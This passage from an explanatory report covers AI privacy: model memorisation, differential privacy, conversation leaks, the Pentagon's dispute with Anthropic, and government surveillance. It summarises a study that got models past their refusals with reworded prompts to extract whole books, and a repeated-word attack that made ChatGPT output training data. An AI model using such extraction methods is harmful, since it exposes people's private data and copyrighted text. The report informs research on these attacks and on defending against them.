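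A narrow duty would avoid some of these problems. Companies would have to report only specific, credible threats that a person had reviewed, and publish how many reports they made and how many proved justified. But requiring a specific threat might have excluded the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI had seen no imminent plan.

### How a model can reveal its training data

Conversations can also leak through the model. OpenAI may train models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and since 2025 Anthropic has asked consumers to choose whether to allow this. If a model memorises a passage, somebody else may be able to retrieve it without access to the stored conversation.

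Researchers often test memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data. If the model produces the next 50 tokens exactly, they count the passage as memorised, because such a long match is very unlikely by chance. Larger models memorise more, and a passage that occurs many times in the data is much more likely to be memorised.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they repeatedly asked for more. For models that refused, they first tried many slightly altered versions of the request until one got past the safeguards. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

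| Model | Had to get past safeguards? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect better safeguards rather than less memorisation. The study also helps to explain why the newspapers and OpenAI disagree about copying, since a determined researcher can extract a whole book from a model that rarely reproduces one for ordinary users.

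A private conversation may appear in the training data only once, which makes it much harder to extract than a famous novel with many copies online, but not always impossible. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's contact details, and at least one passage came from a single document. Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT repeat a word endlessly until it began to output training data. They extracted over 10,000 passages for about $200, and OpenAI then blocked the method.

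Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well, often by comparing the model with similar ones trained without that record. A successful attack can reveal a secret even if the model never repeats any text. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

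It is difficult to tell whether a particular text was used to train a large language model, because these models are usually trained on each text only a few times, among billions of others. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong version of this attack on models with up to a billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, it scored a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker could rarely be sure from such a score whether one person's record was in the training data.

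### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let M be the training method, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results, the method must satisfy

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny extra probability δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would make no difference, and if this held for every record, the model could learn nothing from its data.

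Developers usually do this by changing how training adjusts the weights. At each step, they limit each example's influence and then add random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The noise also hides some of what the model was supposed to learn.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters that it had trained this way from the start, with ε = 2 and δ of about 1 in 10 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a 1 in a million chance when a record is left out of the training data has at most about a 7.4 in a million chance when the record is included. Someone who at first thinks a record is as likely to be in the data as not could become at most about 88% sure that it is, because 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) = 0.88.

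Google found no detectable memorisation when it tested the model with 50-token openings. The cost in quality is clear from a comparison with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 73.0% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0% | 73.8% |

The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Knowledge of individual facts suffered most, probably because a rare fact, like a private detail, may appear in only a few records.

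The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If ten sequences mention the same secret, the combined ε can reach 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, which is practically no guarantee. Differential privacy also does not protect the original conversations, which remain readable wherever the provider stores them.

### Leaks of stored conversations

In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches. Users sharing a conversation by link could tick a box that let search engines find it, and many apparently did not understand what this meant. Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations, some with intimate details, and OpenAI removed the option. Weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button had published them without a clear warning.

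A larger exposure, involving the app Chat & Ask AI, became public in early 2026. The app gives users access to several companies' models, and its maker, Codeway, had set up the database so that almost anyone could sign in as an authorised user. According to 404 Media, a security researcher could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Codeway fixed the error after the researcher reported it. The companies behind the models could not have prevented the exposure, because Codeway kept its own copies of the messages.

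### Ways to keep fewer readable records

The simplest remedy is to delete conversations sooner. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. If Codeway had deleted messages after a day, the researcher would have found far fewer. With early deletion, the provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can no longer connect a suspicious request with one from three months earlier. The remedy also works only if the provider is free to delete, and the court stopped OpenAI from doing so for four months.

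If the model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the conversation is not sent to a provider. The user can still lose the device or have it hacked, but there is no central store from which a thief or a court could obtain millions of people's conversations. Models small enough to run on these devices are less capable, and many phones cannot run even those well. The provider can also detect almost no misuse. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot see repeated attempts or ban anyone.

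Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, tries to combine a larger model on a server with privacy closer to that of a phone:

1. The phone receives proof of which software the available servers are running, signed by keys built into their hardware.
2. It checks that this software matches a version in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect.
3. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
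4. The server answers and deletes the request. Apple has left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running server.

A server running secretly altered software should fail the phone's check, so users do not have to rely only on Apple's promise. They still have to trust Apple's chips and the researchers who examine the software. Similar designs on other hardware have had flaws. In October 2025 researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment but required physical access to the server.

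A sealed server can run a classifier and refuse a dangerous request. But nobody can review the classifier's mistakes, link requests that look harmless on their own, or find out who sent them. On such a system, Anthropic could not have investigated the 2025 espionage campaign in the same way, and OpenAI's staff would not have seen the Tumbler Ridge conversations. A provider could program the server to report flagged conversations to its staff, but staff could then read those conversations, which would raise the same objections as client-side scanning.

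The loss matters less for some uses than for others. Summarising a user's own messages gives an attacker little help, so a provider can offer it on sealed servers with little risk. An agent that writes exploits is more dangerous, so a provider has more reason to keep records of its use for a while. Users would then need to know which kind of service they are using before they start typing.

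## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance

A company that sells an AI model to a government can limit by contract how officials use the model. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Department then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

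### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but always excluded the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

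That autumn the two sides began to negotiate over a new military platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. The dispute then escalated within two weeks:

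- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all companies that do business with the military to do any business with Anthropic.
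- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. In April the government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's new Mythos model.

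### What a supply-chain-risk designation is for

A hostile government could bribe a supplier to hide a listening device in a router, or malicious code in a program, before the military buys it. Congress gave officials the power to exclude such a supplier quickly, without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Hegseth used two separate laws:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
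| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| What officials can forbid | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts under which it works for the agency |
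| Court that heard Anthropic's case | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |

Under both laws, officials must first conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Neither law let Hegseth ban all business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that his order had no statutory basis. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they also told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. For example, a company that makes parts for warships could use it to design parts for ferries. But many customers had already read Hegseth's post by then. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars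 in revenue in 2026.

Critics contested the designation because Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, whereas saboteurs work in secret. The Department could have bought another company's model, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute were among the groups that supported Anthropic in a joint brief.

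### Two courts, two answers

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the company did not meet the definition in the 2010 law, that the government should have heard Anthropic's side before acting, and that officials had punished the company for criticising them. Michael's four-page risk assessment had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation.

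She also found little technical support for the alleged risk. In a statement on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Department had installed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. The Department tests each new model before using it, but ordinary tests can miss a planted backdoor. The worry about updates therefore has some basis, but it applies to every supplier's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models.

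A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute during an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

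Lin had judged similar incidents less serious. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Department that the company did not object.

The judges also disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Department acted only when the negotiations failed, which suggests it cared about the contract. But Michael's assessment cited both the contract terms and the public criticism, so each court could find support in it. Henderson did not reach this question, because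 she concluded the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion.

The different wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, since a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although congressional records show that lawmakers had other threats in mind.

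On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree. At the start of December, the Department could still exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 law, although Lin had ruled the 2010 designation and Hegseth's wider ban unlawful.

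### Should the law or the supplier set the limits?

The government mainly argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Michael said that Anthropic had once proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception, but there might be no time to call during a missile attack.

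The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its plans. But officials may object to a vague term such as "mass surveillance", because they would have to guess whether a particular search was allowed.

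Anthropic can reply that companies often refuse to sell a product for uses it can't safely handle, and that the customer can still buy from someone else. The appeal to "lawful" use is also sound only if the law already protects people adequately. For example, if it is legal to buy the location records of a million Americans, "all lawful uses" includes analysing them.

Anthropic's restrictions would have been a weak safeguard in any case. Lin found that the company could not see what the Department typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, so the Department did not depend on one supplier. EFF opposes using generative AI for mass government surveillance, whoever supplies it. Its analyst Guariglia told Congress that lawmakers have to step in when the military tries to override a company's guardrails.

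### Why expense used to protect people

Combining individually harmless records can reveal a great deal about a person. Guariglia gives the example of someone who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its social media posts, and carries a phone that is near the building during services. A language model could infer from these records that the person belongs to the mosque, even if nobody suspects them of a crime. The same method could reveal an illness, a love affair or a political allegiance.

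A detective could always have worked this out, but only for a few people. In 2014 the privacy researchers Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following someone secretly by car costs about $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days around the clock. Suppose that buying a month of someone's records costs $10 and having a model analyse them costs $5:

| | One person | 10,000 people | 340 million people |
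|---|---|---|---|
| Following by car | $184,800 | $1.8 billion | $63 trillion |
| Buying and analysing records | $15 | $150,000 | $5.1 billion |

Following everyone in the United States for a month would cost about twice what the country produces in a year. Analysing everyone's records, at $15 per person, would cost less than a tenth of what the US spends annually on intelligence. The $15 figure is an assumption, but even at $150 per person an agency could afford to analyse the records of everyone in a large city.

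In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police had to choose whom to follow, and usually chose people they had some reason to suspect. They also could not observe where someone had been before the surveillance began. With stored records, an agency can choose a person today and look up where they were last spring.

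### Buying data without a warrant

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal information. A weather app, for example, may pass its users' locations to an advertising company, which sells the data to a broker. The records may not include names, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school probably belongs to a teacher or pupil who lives in that house.

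In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Government agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply when they buy data that is also for sale to others. An agency can therefore pay a broker for information that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

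In a report released in 2023, advisers to the US intelligence director's office wrote that commercial data has clear intelligence value, but that someone could also use it for blackmail, stalking or public shaming. Supporters of government purchases argue that it makes little sense to deny US agencies data that foreign spies can buy. Congress partly answered this argument in 2024 by prohibiting brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US agencies, unlike foreign ones, can also arrest people in the United States or deport them.

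The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid agencies to buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it expired when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. On 4 June 2026 Guariglia was still urging Congress to enact it, and he told the committee that the intelligence director's office had created a marketplace to make it easier for agencies to buy such data.

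### Section 702

The other route is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. The government can use it to make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets.

The collection includes messages that Americans send to targets. Suppose a student in Michigan emails a cousin in Jordan whom the National Security Agency (NSA) is monitoring. The NSA is not allowed to target the student, but it can obtain the emails. The FBI can then search part of the collection for the student's name without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the FBI would normally need a warrant to get the same emails from the student's provider.

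In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress instead renewed Section 702 for two years with tighter internal rules. The intelligence director's office reported that the FBI's searches for Americans then fell from about 57,000 in a year to about 5,500. In a ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York found that such searches had violated the Fourth Amendment in one man's case.

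The renewal was due to expire in April 2026. That June, Guariglia said Section 702 was still one of the NSA's major sources of digital communications, and asked Congress for "meaningful reform". AI makes the question of reform more urgent, because an agency could have a model read all the messages it has collected instead of searching them for a few names.

### Hidden errors and the agencies' case

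EFF also argues that secrecy and hurried review will hide the mistakes of AI surveillance. A model may confuse two people with the same name, or mistake a courier who delivers to a mosque for a member. An official with hundreds of cases to review may approve the model's conclusions without checking them. As with scanning private messages, even a small error rate affects many innocent people when a system examines millions.

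Someone who loses a job or gets stopped at an airport because of such an error may never learn the reason. The government can classify the records, and the supplier can claim that its model is a trade secret. Guariglia warns that independent auditors, people suing the government and anyone whose liberties the system affects may then be unable to examine it. In his oral testimony, he mentioned an AI error that sent Department of Homeland Security recruits into the field without proper training. The public found out about that error but might not find out about a similar one in a classified program.

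The security agencies answer that people can also die when information goes unanalysed. They collect far more than people can read, and a model might link a threat in one language and a purchase in another country to the same plot. Officials say Section 702 helped identify the hacker and recover most of the ransom after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which cut off much of the fuel supply to the US East Coast. They also point out that some searches for Americans protect those Americans. In 2021, about 1.9 million of the FBI's search terms related to potential victims of foreign hackers trying to get into critical infrastructure.

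Software could even reduce the number of private messages that people read by discarding irrelevant ones first. These are good reasons to use AI on information an agency has properly obtained, but weaker reasons to collect more of it or to keep error rates secret. An agency would not have to name any target to publish how often its staff overruled a model. Guariglia wants Congress to have more access to such information and judges to have more control over surveillance.

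### Surveillance systems as targets

Police in many US cities already combine hundreds of sources of data in "real-time crime centers". One common source is Flock Safety, a company whose cameras photograph passing cars and record their number plates. More than 5,000 police agencies use its products, and many let other agencies search their records. Police value the network for finding stolen cars and missing people, but it would be equally useful to a stalker or a foreign spy.

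In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people as well as cars, were open to anyone on the internet. The researchers Jon Gaines and Benn Jordan had found them with a search engine for connected devices. Without a password, they could watch live video, download the previous 30 days of recordings and change the cameras' settings. Reporters confirmed this by standing in front of some of the cameras and watching themselves online. Flock said it had misconfigured a very small number of devices and fixed the problem.

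Gaines had also found dozens of weaknesses in Flock's equipment, including a way to take control of a camera by pressing a button on it in a certain pattern. Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access to the device and detailed knowledge of how it works. Those requirements limit the danger, but the cameras stand on poles beside public roads.

Stolen passwords could expose much more, because a police account gives access to the shared records. In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock for not requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. They cited evidence that thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. Flock answered that it had made the second proof the default for new customers a year earlier, and that 97% of its police customers used it. If Flock has 5,000 police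 customers, the remaining 3% would be about 150 agencies.

Requiring a second proof of identity does not stop misuse by someone who is entitled to sign in. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's cameras 228 times to track a former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. Agencies can check the search records for such misuse, but the most reliable protection is to keep less data. Flock normally deletes its records after 30 days. New Hampshire requires police to delete number-plate records within three minutes unless they lead to an alert or an arrest. Officers there can still spot a stolen car as it passes a camera, but after a kidnapping they cannot look up which cars were nearby the day before.
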